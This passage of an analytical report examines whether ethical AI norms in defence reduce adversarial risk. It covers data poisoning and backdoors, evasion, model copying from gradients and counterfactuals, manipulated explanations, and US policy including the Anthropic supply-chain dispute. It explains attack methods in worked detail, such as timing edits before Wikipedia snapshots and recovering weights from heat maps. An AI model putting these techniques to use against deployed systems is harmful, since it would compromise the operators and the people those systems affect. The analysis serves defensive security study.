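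With the poisoned pickup detector, only the records would help an investigator find the 250 bad pictures. The declaration does nothing by itself, and the procedure helps only if somebody follows it properly. A company can keep complete records without caring about ethics, for instance because it needs them to pay its labellers by the picture.

Most official guidance consists of procedures. Blanchard and colleagues describe the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, which assigns tasks to offices but gives no method for resolving conflicts between principles. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, published questions and worksheets for each stage of a project. One question is whether the team has clearly defined its tasks, but the guidance doesn't explain what counts as a good answer. The Australian method has a checklist, a matrix that names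 a person responsible for each ethical risk, and a plan that contractors must supply for riskier projects.

Blanchard and colleagues object that this approach leaves hard ethical decisions to developers and operators who may lack the expertise to make them. They also expect compliance to be superficial if it is measured only with numbers. Both problems help an attacker, because a team can complete every worksheet without changing the detector it delivers.

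### What is in force in late 2026

Britain's JSP 936 has applied since November 2024, and NATO kept its six principles when it revised its AI strategy that year. Neither appears to have changed since.

The American position is much less clear. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy in a memorandum (Department of War, 2026). He orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to avoid models whose suppliers restrict lawful military applications. He wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

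The strategy's section on "Responsible AI" has the subtitle "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Defense One (2026) reads the strategy as treating responsible AI and ethical considerations as "blockers" to eliminate, which goes a little further than the text. Hegseth's list of areas to clear of blockers covers data sharing, permission to operate systems, testing and certification, contracting and hiring, but doesn't mention ethics. For security, faster testing and certification may matter more than the rhetoric about idealism, because 30 days gives red teams little time to find weaknesses in a new model.

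Hegseth neither repeals nor mentions the 2020 principles, but he orders the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. He also sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not based on statute. The principles came from an earlier Secretary of Defense, not from Congress, so the board could presumably waive procedures that rest on them. It can't waive the security policy that Congress required in Section 1512 of the 2026 defence act. A Pentagon project may therefore have a firmer duty to consider data poisoning than bias.

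### The dispute with Anthropic

The strategy's "any lawful use" clause led to a public dispute over an ethical norm that a supplier wanted to keep. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the company's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

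Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He set a deadline of 27 February 2026. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

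Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second statute covers risks from "any person", and that the majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought that this statute, too, required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*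 (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse thought it would probably grant the request (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

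The lawsuits are mainly about free speech and procurement law, but some of the facts in them are relevant to security. The two limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used its model. The limits therefore did not affect how easy Claude was to mislead. Like restricted permissions, however, they could reduce the harm from a successful attack by keeping a misled model away from weapons.

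The government first argued that Anthropic could access its models after delivery, but later dropped this claim. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government also conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never accessed the model again. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also considered updates Anthropic could in theory supply.

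Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California court describes what appears to be the same incident. It says the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government version, and that Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. This fear is relevant to the security argument because training a model to refuse harmful requests is an ethical norm in the technical sense. An opponent who learned to provoke refusals at a critical moment would have a new way to stop the military from using its own system.

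### Four claims in one

The claim that ethical design lowers the risk from adversarial attacks combines four claims, and all of them have to be true:

1. Norms change what developers do.
2. What developers do differently changes the system.
3. The changed system is harder to attack, or does less harm when an attack succeeds.
4. No side effect cancels the gain.

Suppose a ministry adopts a traceability rule after the pickup strike. The contractor may ignore the rule, or comply by filling in the labellers' names from memory at the end of the project, which would leave the detector unchanged. Even accurate records won't prevent poisoning unless somebody uses them, for example to check all the work of a labeller whose pictures contain several odd mistakes. An enemy who stole a complete record of where the pictures came from could also use it to build a better substitute model.

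The norm could also help by changing how people use the system. A commander who must apply human judgement before a strike may catch a detector's false label even if developers have not changed the detector. For norms of this kind, the first two claims have to cover users as well as developers.

A chain like this is weaker than its parts. If a norm has a 70% chance of passing each of the four steps, given that it passed the ones before, the chance that it works is

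$$0.7^4 \approx 24\%$$

The 70% is made up, but the arithmetic is a reason not to accept the conclusion just because each step sounds likely.

### Does a code of ethics change what developers do?

The best-known experiment on the first step comes from civilian software. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

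All participants then read 11 short stories about ethical problems at work, most based on questions developers had posted online. For each story, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any story, for either students or professionals. Excluding two students who had barely looked at the code of ethics did not change this result.

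The table gives the share of participants who chose a particular answer in three of the stories. The first is based on the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. The second resembles the case of an engineer who took self-driving car code home from Waymo and later joined Uber.

| Answer | Students with code | Students without | Professionals with code | Professionals without |
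|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the test-evading software | 17% | 21% | 43% | 38% |
| Copy company data to a personal drive | 0% | 3% | 10% | 11% |
| First option in another story on intellectual property | 45% | 47% | 71% | 50% |

Around four in ten professionals were willing to build software that cheats a test, and the code of ethics did not visibly discourage them. The 21-point gap in the last row could be due to chance. With groups of 49 and 56 people, chance alone can easily produce gaps of up to about 19 points, and in 11 independent comparisons there is a 43% chance of at least one gap that would look significant on its own. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

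By the same arithmetic, an experiment of this size would probably have missed the effect if the code had changed the answers of one professional in ten. The null result is therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect but little evidence against a small one, which might still be worth having across thousands of developers.

The comparison group was also told that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding the text of a code to a general appeal to ethics. Participants read the imaginary company's code once, and nobody checked their work or could fire them. They also reported what they would do, and people may behave worse under a real deadline.

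One incidental finding is more encouraging. None of the 19 students who mentioned recognising the Volkswagen story chose to build the cheating software, while students who hadn't mentioned it were significantly more likely to. The comparison wasn't randomised, so students who follow the news may simply have been more careful. But it is possible that developers learn more from a well-told account of a disaster than from a page of principles, and a ministry could test this at little expense with the story of a poisoned detector.

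Earlier research on codes of ethics in other fields had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. They also cite a study of information systems staff in which codes did little to prevent computer misuse. Later writers have mostly relied on the 2018 experiment or on argument. Blanchard and colleagues cite the experiment as a reason to doubt that principles inform decisions. Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues make a philosophical argument, in a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that codes can barely guide ethical decisions in software development.

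All of this concerns norms as stated values. A required procedure may work differently, because a contractor who won't get paid until it hands over its labelling records has a clear reason to keep them. The experiment didn't test enforcement. Anthropic is one example of a developer that held to a norm under heavy pressure, when its agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. But the company had chosen the norm itself, and the norm's effect was on a contract, so this example doesn't show that a contractor will take a ministry's principles equally seriously.

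### When the claim is true by definition

Ethical design reduces attacks by definition if security counts as part of ethics. The American principle of reliability requires testing for security, NATO's version adds robustness, and Britain expects its systems to be robust and secure. If a detector must resist attack to comply with these principles, then every compliant detector resists attack. If one fails against a painted truck, its owner can reply that it wasn't truly compliant. No experiment could refute such a claim, so it gives a buyer no reason to expect the other principles to reduce attacks.

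Tuovinen and Halunen point out that ethicists don't usually treat security this way. They draw on an earlier review of 84 documents with AI ethics principles or guidelines, which sorted the contents into eleven values. Transparency was the most common, followed by justice and fairness, then the avoidance of harm. Security was not among the eleven, but it came up under privacy and the avoidance of harm as something a system needs in order to respect those values. Some documents give it more prominence, such as the Asilomar AI Principles, which call for systems to be safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime.

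The argument that ethical norms reduce risk is more likely to be circular for defence principles than for most civilian ones, because the defence principles include security under one of their few headings.

Treating security as a means also makes it clearer that fairness depends on security, since an attacker who poisons training data can make a fair system unfair. It doesn't follow that security depends on fairness. Defining a system as fair only if it stays fair under attack would make the argument circular again. In practice, developers measure fairness on ordinary test data, and a system with a backdoor can pass such a test.

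Tuovinen and Halunen add that the two fields often aim to protect different people. Ethics documents describe security as an operator's duty to the people its system affects, whereas the operator traditionally puts its own assets first. The operator sees a person who wears a pattern to avoid face recognition as an attacker, even though that person may be defending a right to privacy that the operator's own principles recognise.

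A similar confusion arises when an organisation adopts ordinary security practices and calls them responsible AI. In *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, Galinkin (2022) argues that the usual fairness metrics and explanations often fall short when a system has adversaries. He proposes borrowing design review, threat modelling, penetration testing (staged break-ins) and incident response from information security. These proposals are sensible, but if a ministry follows them and its systems become harder to attack, the improvement comes from threat modelling and penetration testing, which would have worked equally well under another name.

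The label might still matter if it persuades people to do security work that they would otherwise skip, but that depends on whether norms change what developers do.

It remains to be tested whether norms that people adopt for other reasons also protect against attack. These norms include traceability, explainability, fairness, privacy and human judgement. The ability to switch a system off is a borderline case, because it is meant to stop a malfunction whatever the cause.

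### How one could measure a reduction

Exposure is the expected harm from attacks over some period. For each type of attack k, let n_k be the number of attempts, s_k the share that succeed and l_k the average loss from a success. Then

$$E = \sum_k n_k \, s_k \, l_k$$

A norm measurably reduces risk if it lowers E against an attacker who knows about the norm and adapts to it. The figures in this example are invented, and the unit of loss is arbitrary. Without the norm, an agency faces two poisoning attempts a year, each with a 40% chance of succeeding and causing a loss of 5, and ten evasion attempts, each with a 10% chance of succeeding and causing a loss of 1. The norm is a record-keeping rule that halves the success rate of poisoning but makes it easier for the enemy to learn how the model works.

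| Case | Poisoning | Evasion | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the norm | 2 × 0.40 × 5 = 4.0 | 10 × 0.10 × 1 = 1.0 | 5.0 |
| With the norm, evasion success rises to 15% | 2 × 0.20 × 5 = 2.0 | 10 × 0.15 × 1 = 1.5 | 3.5 |
| With the norm, evasion success rises to 40% | 2 × 0.20 × 5 = 2.0 | 10 × 0.40 × 1 = 4.0 | 6.0 |

In both of the last two rows, the norm has the effect on poisoning that its supporters promised, but in one of them the agency would be better off without it. The norm breaks even when 30% of evasion attacks succeed. A study that measured only poisoning would show the same success in both cases.

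The table also assumes that the enemy goes on attacking in the same way. If the norm makes poisoning less rewarding, he may give up one poisoning attempt and use the effort for ten more evasion attempts. At a 15% success rate for evasion, exposure is then

$$1 \times 0.20 \times 5 + 20 \times 0.15 \times 1 = 4.0$$

which is still an improvement on 5.0, but a smaller one than the 3.5 in the table.

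The number of attempts is the hardest figure to get, since nobody knows how often opponents attack military AI. A defender can partly avoid this problem by working out what ratio of poisoning to evasion attempts would make the norm worthwhile. In the example, the norm saves 1 unit for each poisoning attempt. If it raises evasion success to 40%, it adds 0.3 units for each evasion attempt, so it is worthwhile only if the agency expects more than three poisoning attempts for every ten evasion attempts. If evasion success rises only to 15%, the threshold falls to one for every twenty. An intelligence service may be able to estimate this ratio even if it can't estimate the totals.

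Losses are difficult for a different reason, because combining a civilian death and a wasted missile in one total requires a moral judgement that isn't part of the formula. Reporting such losses separately is better than hiding that judgement in one number. Some norms may also reduce risk only by reducing the loss from each successful attack. If human review halved the loss from each successful poisoning attack and changed nothing else, exposure in the example would fall from 5.0 to 3.0, although the attack success rate would not change.

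A convincing experiment would build the same system twice, with and without the norm, and have a red team attack both versions with several methods. The red team would need to know about the norm and have time to adapt to it. Comparing agencies that follow a norm with agencies that don't would be much less informative, because those that follow it may also have more money and better engineers. Both versions should also get equal effort, because a norm could work better than doing nothing and still be a poor use of the time. If developers spend 500 hours on documentation for one version, they should spend 500 hours on something else for the other, such as robust training.

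None of the studies discussed here makes that comparison. McNamara and colleagues recorded what developers said they would do, and nobody built or attacked a system. Galinkin proposes a process but does not measure its effects. Tuovinen and Halunen counted incidents but did not compare victims by the norms they followed. DARPA's SABER programme has the right kind of red team, but its published plan compares attackers with different levels of access, rather than vehicles built with and without a norm. It is far easier to change one technical property of a model and measure the effect on one attack's success rate. That gives only one value of s in the formula, and the example with evasion at 40% shows why one value is not enough.

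## Whether transparency helps the defender or the attacker

The invented record-keeping rule in that example made poisoning harder but evasion easier. Transparency norms are especially likely to have such mixed effects, because information that helps an engineer find a fault can also help an enemy exploit it. The effect depends on what information is shared and with whom, and people use "transparency" to mean several different things. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, note that developers sometimes treat it as a synonym for explainability, and NATO's principles put explainability and traceability under one heading.

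Traceability means keeping records of data, model versions and decisions, mostly for engineers and investigators. Explainability means giving reasons for a particular output, usually to the operator who has to act on it. Disclosure means telling outsiders how developers built or defended a system.

### Records that expose a changed file

The simplest protective record is a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing one pixel in an image produces a completely different code, and with modern hash functions, nobody knows a practical way to make a harmful file whose hash matches that of a harmless one. A digital signature ties the hash to the holder of a secret key, so a forger who replaces both the file and its hash still can't produce a valid signature without that key.

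The main official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends a signed database that engineers can add to but can't rewrite. Anyone who changes an item signs the new version, which becomes a separate entry. Before each training run, software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the engineers stop the run and audit the whole database. An intruder who relabels a few hundred stored images would need a valid signing key to avoid detection.

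Hashes also protect against an attacker who buys expired web domains and replaces the pictures that a public data set links to. According to the NSA, about $1,000 often buys enough of a data set to poison it effectively, and $60 can be enough for COYO-700M. If the curator publishes a hash for every picture, developers can discard any download that doesn't match. This should stop replaced files almost completely, but a picture also fails the check if the site's legitimate owner resizes it, so the usable data set shrinks over time.

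A bill of materials lists the data sets, base model and software libraries in a system, with their versions. If someone discovers a backdoor in a popular base model, an agency with such lists can quickly find every detector built on it, although the lists don't prevent poisoning. NSA advises developers to track the training data behind any earlier models theirs is built on and to ask suppliers to certify that the data contains nothing known to be compromised, but a supplier can honestly certify this without checking thoroughly.

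Records help most with undoing the damage. In the pickup case, suppose 50 labellers each handled 2,000 of the 100,000 training pictures. Once investigators find one suspicious pickup, they can look up its labeller in the log and recheck 2,000 pictures instead of 100,000. They can then remove the bad ones and retrain the model, or go back to a version from before that labeller started. If the enemy had added five pictures through each of the 50 labellers' accounts, the log would narrow the search much less.

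### Data that was false from the start

A bribed labeller can sign his own false labels, and they will pass every later check because a hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since somebody recorded it. The NSA acknowledges a similar limit for content credentials, which are signed records of where a picture or other media file came from and how it was edited. They provide context but can't establish by themselves whether the content is true.

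Wikipedia is exposed to this problem because it publishes copies of its text twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit pages just before the copy is made, leaving editors no time to undo the changes. NSA cites an analysis which found that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Everyone who downloads the copy gets the poisoned text with a valid hash. Wikipedia could copy pages in random order or delay publication until reviewers have checked recent edits, but reviewers may miss an edit that looks harmless to a human.

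Text and pictures collected from the open web have no curated original to compare against. For these, the NSA suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. That makes poisoning harder, but a military developer would also discard rare pictures, such as the only three photographs of a new launcher.

Some of NSA's other advice is less convincing against backdoors. It suggests adding clean data until the model "forgets" a few poisoned examples. In the 250-document experiments, extra clean data gave hardly any protection against a rare trigger. NSA also treats an abrupt change in performance as a sign of attack, but a backdoor has no noticeable effect until somebody uses it.

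The guidance includes figures for the cost and reach of attacks but none for how much its controls reduce them. This gap hardly matters for files changed after their hashes are recorded, because hashing reliably detects such changes, but it matters a lot for poisoning as a whole, since an attacker who can no longer replace files may submit false ones instead.

### What an explanation can show an operator

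A common kind of explanation is a heat map that shows how much each part of a picture contributed to the output. For the linear tank detector, the contributions are easy to calculate:

$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+b$$

Pixel i contributes w_i x_i. In the backdoor example, the attacker's white square contributed −5 in total. A heat map of these contributions would show a bright block in an otherwise empty corner, and even an operator who had never heard of backdoors might ask why the corner mattered more than the tank. This is a good argument for using explanations as a security measure.

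Maps of each pixel's contribution help much less against faint noise. The evasion attack on the same kind of detector shifted each pixel's contribution by only 0.0003 on average. A mid-grey pixel with an average weight contributes 0.005, so the colours on the map would change by about 6%, and no spot would look suspicious.

A heat map also helps only if the operator opens it and reads it correctly. If a detector misses a tank, there is no detection to explain, so nobody is likely to open the map. With the poisoned pickup detector, the map would probably highlight the roof rack. That is part of the vehicle, so the operator might take it as confirmation.

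An attacker who knows that operators check explanations can try to manipulate those too. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, survey more than 50 papers on such attacks and possible defences. In the most common attack, the label stays the same but the explanation changes. If g(x) is the heat map for input x, the attacker looks for a small change d that achieves

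$$\max_{\|d\|_\infty\le e}\ \|g(x+d)-g(x)\|$$

while the model still gives the same label. In one example, a picture of a dog remains a "dog" to the model and looks unchanged to a human, but the heat map highlights something completely different.

A backdoor trigger can cause a wrong label with either a misleading explanation or one that looks normal. An operator who checks the explanation for a highlighted corner would miss the second kind of attack. A dishonest supplier can also adjust a model so that its explanations look harmless in an audit while its accuracy hardly changes. Baniecki and Biecek add that people who judge explanations only by eye may favour methods that merely look convincing.

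Averaging several explanation methods gives some protection, because an attack designed for one method often has less effect on the others. But an adaptive attacker can target the average. An odd explanation is a good reason to investigate, but a normal one is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the input or the model.

### Copying a model from its explanations

Explanations also help an attacker who wants to copy the model. Without them, copying the linear tank detector takes 10,001 queries. Many heat maps use the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. In a linear model, this is simply the list of weights:

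$$\nabla_x f(x)=(w_1,\dots,w_n)$$

One gradient therefore reveals all 10,000 weights at once, and the score for the same picture gives the constant b.

In a larger network, one gradient reveals only the weights of the linear piece that contains the input. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) shows how to recover a whole network with one hidden layer. The attacker moves along a line through the input space and looks for points where the gradient changes suddenly. Each change marks the border between two pieces and reveals the weights of one hidden unit, except for their sign, which takes a few more queries to find. The total number of queries depends on the number of hidden units but not on the number of pixels.

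Milli and colleagues also trained copies of several image classifiers, with and without gradients. The table shows roughly how many queries the copies needed.

| Model copied | Pictures | Queries with gradients | Ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network | Handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
| Small convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10,000 |

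For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. They helped very little when the attacker copied VGG11 using the ResNet-18 design, so knowing the target model's design can matter. Having the right images mattered less for simple models. With random noise as input, ten gradient queries produced a copy of the small digit classifier that was 84% accurate, compared with 71% for 10,000 ordinary queries. This weakens any defence that relies on the enemy lacking training images. Smoothing the gradients to make clearer heat maps gave almost no protection.

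Explanations that contain no gradients can also reveal a model. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input that would have received a different answer, such as "this shipment would not have been flagged if it had weighed 40 kilograms less". Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use counterfactuals to copy models made of decision trees, which split the data at fixed values. Suppose a model has two inputs, each between 0 and 1. The attacker queries the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), and learns that the nearest input with a different answer is (0.5, 0.4). The model must therefore split the second input at 0.4, so the attacker divides the input space there and repeats the procedure in both halves. If a region contains no counterfactual, the model gives every point in it the same label.

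The copy gives the same answer as the original for every input. Making it can take on the order of 100,000 queries in the worst case for a model with 5 inputs and 10 splits on each. The attack also requires a service that always returns the nearest counterfactual and lets the attacker restrict the search to one region, which a defender need not offer.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found that no type of explanation is always unsafe. They warn that a successful attack doesn't prove that the explanations caused its success, because researchers often improve several parts of an attack at once. A fairer test compares the same attack with and without explanations. When Yan and colleagues did this, explanations raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and 9.25 points on CIFAR-10. The large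 savings with raw gradients are therefore not typical of all explanations. In another study, heat maps from two other popular methods, LIME and SHAP, didn't help to copy an image classifier.

An explanation can also reveal the input. If an explanation shows that a factor contributed 0.6 to a linear model's score, and the reader knows the factor's weight is 0.3, the reader can calculate that its value was 2. Luo and colleagues demonstrated a more general version of this attack on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, according to Oksuz and colleagues. An officer might use a decision-support system's explanation of a recommendation to work out classified data he isn't cleared to see.

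Switching explanations off removes only part of the attacker's advantage, because attackers can estimate explanations from the model's ordinary answers. Adding noise has had mixed results. In one study, simple noise changed the accuracy of copied models by at most 0.65 points. In another, clipping, masking and noise together cut leaks about whose data was used in training by 46.5 to 95%, with little loss of usefulness. Query limits become less effective as each answer reveals more. The small digit classifier was copied after ten queries, whereas the copying detector PRADA needs at least 50.

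Tuovinen and Halunen see such attacks more as a reminder to defend explainable systems with particular care than as a true trade-off. That view is reasonable for a coarse heat map on a closed network, where the attacker must first control a connected machine. It is too optimistic for raw gradients, because in a linear model the gradients are the weights the defender wants to keep secret. A sensible compromise is to show operators which part of a picture mattered and give gradients only to engineers who already have access to the model.

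### A game about admitting to a defence

Disclosure can help even an attacker who never queries the model. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested what happens when a defender reveals only whether a model is protected against evasion, for example by robust training. The attacker uses a transfer attack and must decide whether to build it on a protected or an unprotected substitute model.

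The study covered nine attacks and 181 image classifiers, 18 of which served as substitutes. On average, attacks worked best when the substitute and the target were both protected or both unprotected. Unprotected CIFAR-10 models kept an accuracy of only 23% against attacks built on unprotected substitutes, compared with 73% when the substitute was a typical protected model. The difference was smaller for protected targets, which kept 85% against attacks built on unprotected substitutes and 79% against those built on protected ones.

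Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which each side picks one of two options. The table shows the average accuracy of the defender's model on ImageNet, a large public set of everyday photographs, under one attack, VNI-FGSM.

| | Defender uses an unprotected model | Defender uses a protected model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses an unprotected substitute | 41.84% | 69.99% |
| Attacker uses a protected substitute | 65.16% | 63.59% |

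If the defender must announce the choice, the attacker will match it. An unprotected model then scores 41.84% and a protected one 63.59%, so the defender should choose protection. If the choice stays secret, the defender can do slightly better by sometimes using an unprotected model, which the attacker won't expect. The best probability q of doing so makes both substitutes equally effective:

$$41.84q+69.99(1-q)=65.16q+63.59(1-q)$$

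This gives q ≈ 21.5% and an average accuracy of 63.93%, so secrecy adds 0.34 percentage points. With the same attack on CIFAR-10, secrecy adds nothing, because the protected model is better whichever substitute the attacker uses.

Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and data set, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could choose any of the nine attacks, it added 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10. Protecting the model helped far more. On ImageNet, the protected model scored almost 22 points higher than the unprotected one, even when the attacker knew which one was in use.

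Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can "non-trivially" damage robustness, but these numbers look rather small to me. The ImageNet averages come from only 17 protected targets, so a difference of a third of a point might disappear with another selection of models. The attacker in the study could also alter every pixel, which an enemy painting a real object cannot do. On the other hand, the study measured the effect of revealing just one fact. Publishing the training images or the list of sensors could harm a defender much more.

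The game also lets the defender announce only a definite choice of model. A defender who instead published the policy "we use an unprotected model 21.5% of the time" would need to keep only the day's choice secret. Knowing the policy wouldn't help the attacker, because both substitutes work equally well against that mixture.

### Secrecy as a bonus

Cryptography has an old rule on a similar question. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything but the key. Designs leak and take years to replace, while a key can be changed in moments. Outsiders can also find mistakes in a published design before an enemy exploits them.

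Machine-learning models fit this rule poorly because they have no small key that engineers could change after an enemy captures the rest. The nearest equivalents are a random choice between models and the secret shuffling of pixels that RAND tested. Secrecy has some value, but in RAND's CIFAR-10 experiment even an attacker who knew neither the data nor the design cut accuracy to 18%, so secrecy there would have helped the defender very little.

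It makes more sense to test a system as if the enemy knew how it worked, but still keep the details secret. Openness in research also has benefits that the game leaves out. Fenaux and colleagues could run their study only because other researchers had published protected models. They found that earlier tests, which used only unprotected substitutes, had underestimated the damage to protected models by a factor of up to 3.73. Defenders who relied on those tests would have overestimated their models' safety.

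A ministry can disclose different amounts to different audiences. Sanderson and colleagues advise designers to consider who a system should be transparent to and what information that audience needs. Voters could learn that a detector has protection against evasion and that a red team has tested it, which on the evidence of the game would do the defender little harm. Auditors with security clearances could see the data records, the test results and the gradients.

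The auditors' access also needs limits. Oksuz and colleagues recommend restricting their privileges, because records from training can help an attacker find out whose data a model learned from. For stored explanations, they recommend narrow permissions, encryption, deletion dates and a log of who looked at what. A ministry could go further by having auditors work on its computers and take away only their conclusions.

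A dozen auditors will probably find fewer flaws than hundreds of outside researchers would. The ministry could publish a similar, unclassified model for those researchers to attack, but if it were similar enough for their findings to apply to the classified model, an enemy could also use it to develop attacks that transfer to the classified one.

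## What fairness and privacy requirements do to a model's resistance

Developers usually meet fairness and privacy requirements by altering a model's training data or training process. These requirements therefore change the model itself, unlike transparency rules, which mostly change what people know about it. They can make the model easier or harder to attack even if the enemy never learns of them.

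### Equal error rates in defence

Defence principles ask for less bias without saying how to measure it. One common technical requirement is accuracy parity, which means that a model makes mistakes about equally often in every group:

$$\left|\Pr(f_\theta(X)\neq Y \mid A=a)-\Pr(f_\theta(X)\neq Y)\right|\le\alpha$$

Here A is the group and α is the largest gap allowed. If a model is wrong 5% of the time overall and α is one percentage point, its error rate in each group must lie between 4% and 6%.

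For face recognition at a checkpoint, the groups could be men and women, or people of different ethnic origins. Sanderson and colleagues cite the relatively low accuracy of such systems for women with darker skin. For a model that helps to tell civilians from combatants, the groups could be regions, since civilian clothes and vehicles differ from place to place. A force would have to compare each kind of error separately, because two regions could both have a 5% error rate even if the model mistakes civilians for combatants in one and overlooks combatants in the other.

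### Moving the boundary towards the crowd

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, believed they were the first to show that enforcing fairness can make a model more vulnerable to evasion. They explain this effect in terms of the distance to the decision boundary, which is how far an input can change before the model's answer changes.

Suppose a model gives every truck a score and calls it military if the score is above a threshold. Civilian and military trucks are equally common. Civilian trucks look much alike, so their scores cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Military trucks vary more, so their scores spread around 6 with a standard deviation of 2. The scores are invented, but the thresholds in the table follow from Tran and colleagues' formulas. The last column shows the case where an attacker can move any score by up to 1.

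| Threshold | Civilian trucks misjudged | Military trucks misjudged | Average error | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 (equal error rates) | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.3% |
| 2.22 (fewest errors) | 1.3% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.6% |
| 2.66 (fewest errors under attack) | 0.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 8.5% |

To equalise the error rates, the developer has to move the threshold towards the civilian cluster. More civilian trucks then lie just below it, where a small change to the input can get them classified as military. Under attack, the error rates are no longer equal, and the model misclassifies 15.9% of civilian trucks and 6.7% of military ones.

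The proof covers only this simple case, in which the groups are the same as the categories the model has to tell apart. Tran and colleagues therefore also trained deep networks, with a penalty for unequal losses:

$$\min_\theta\ L(D)+\lambda\sum_a\left|L(D_a)-L(D)\right|$$

L(D) is the average loss on all the data, L(D_a) is the average loss on group a, and λ sets how much unfairness counts. The experiments used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and UTKFace (over 20,000 face photographs, grouped by ethnicity or age). As λ rose, error rates became more equal across groups, but the networks made more mistakes on unaltered pictures and the average distance to the decision boundary fell sharply. Boundary errors, in which a small change flips a correct answer, were up to 9% larger than in ordinary models.

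Their remedy is to cap the loss. Ordinary loss functions give a badly misclassified picture a huge loss, so a few hopeless cases can drag the boundary into a dense cluster. The ramp loss never exceeds 1:

$$\min(1,\ \max(0,\ 1-y f(x)))$$

where y is +1 or −1. A hopeless case then counts no more than one that is only just on the wrong side. In the vast majority of their tests, this made models both fairer and more robust than the standard loss did.

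### Fairness and robust training together

A newer experiment suggests that the conflict is smaller if developers also train for robustness. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained models on 45,222 census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They limited how much the share of predicted high earners could differ between men and women. The table gives their results for a small neural network when an attacker can alter six numerical fields, such as age and working hours. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies for high and low earners.

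| Training | Accuracy under attack | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 24.2 points |
| Robust | 74.2% | 18.9 points |
| Robust, with a limit on the gap | 71.1% | 9.6 points |

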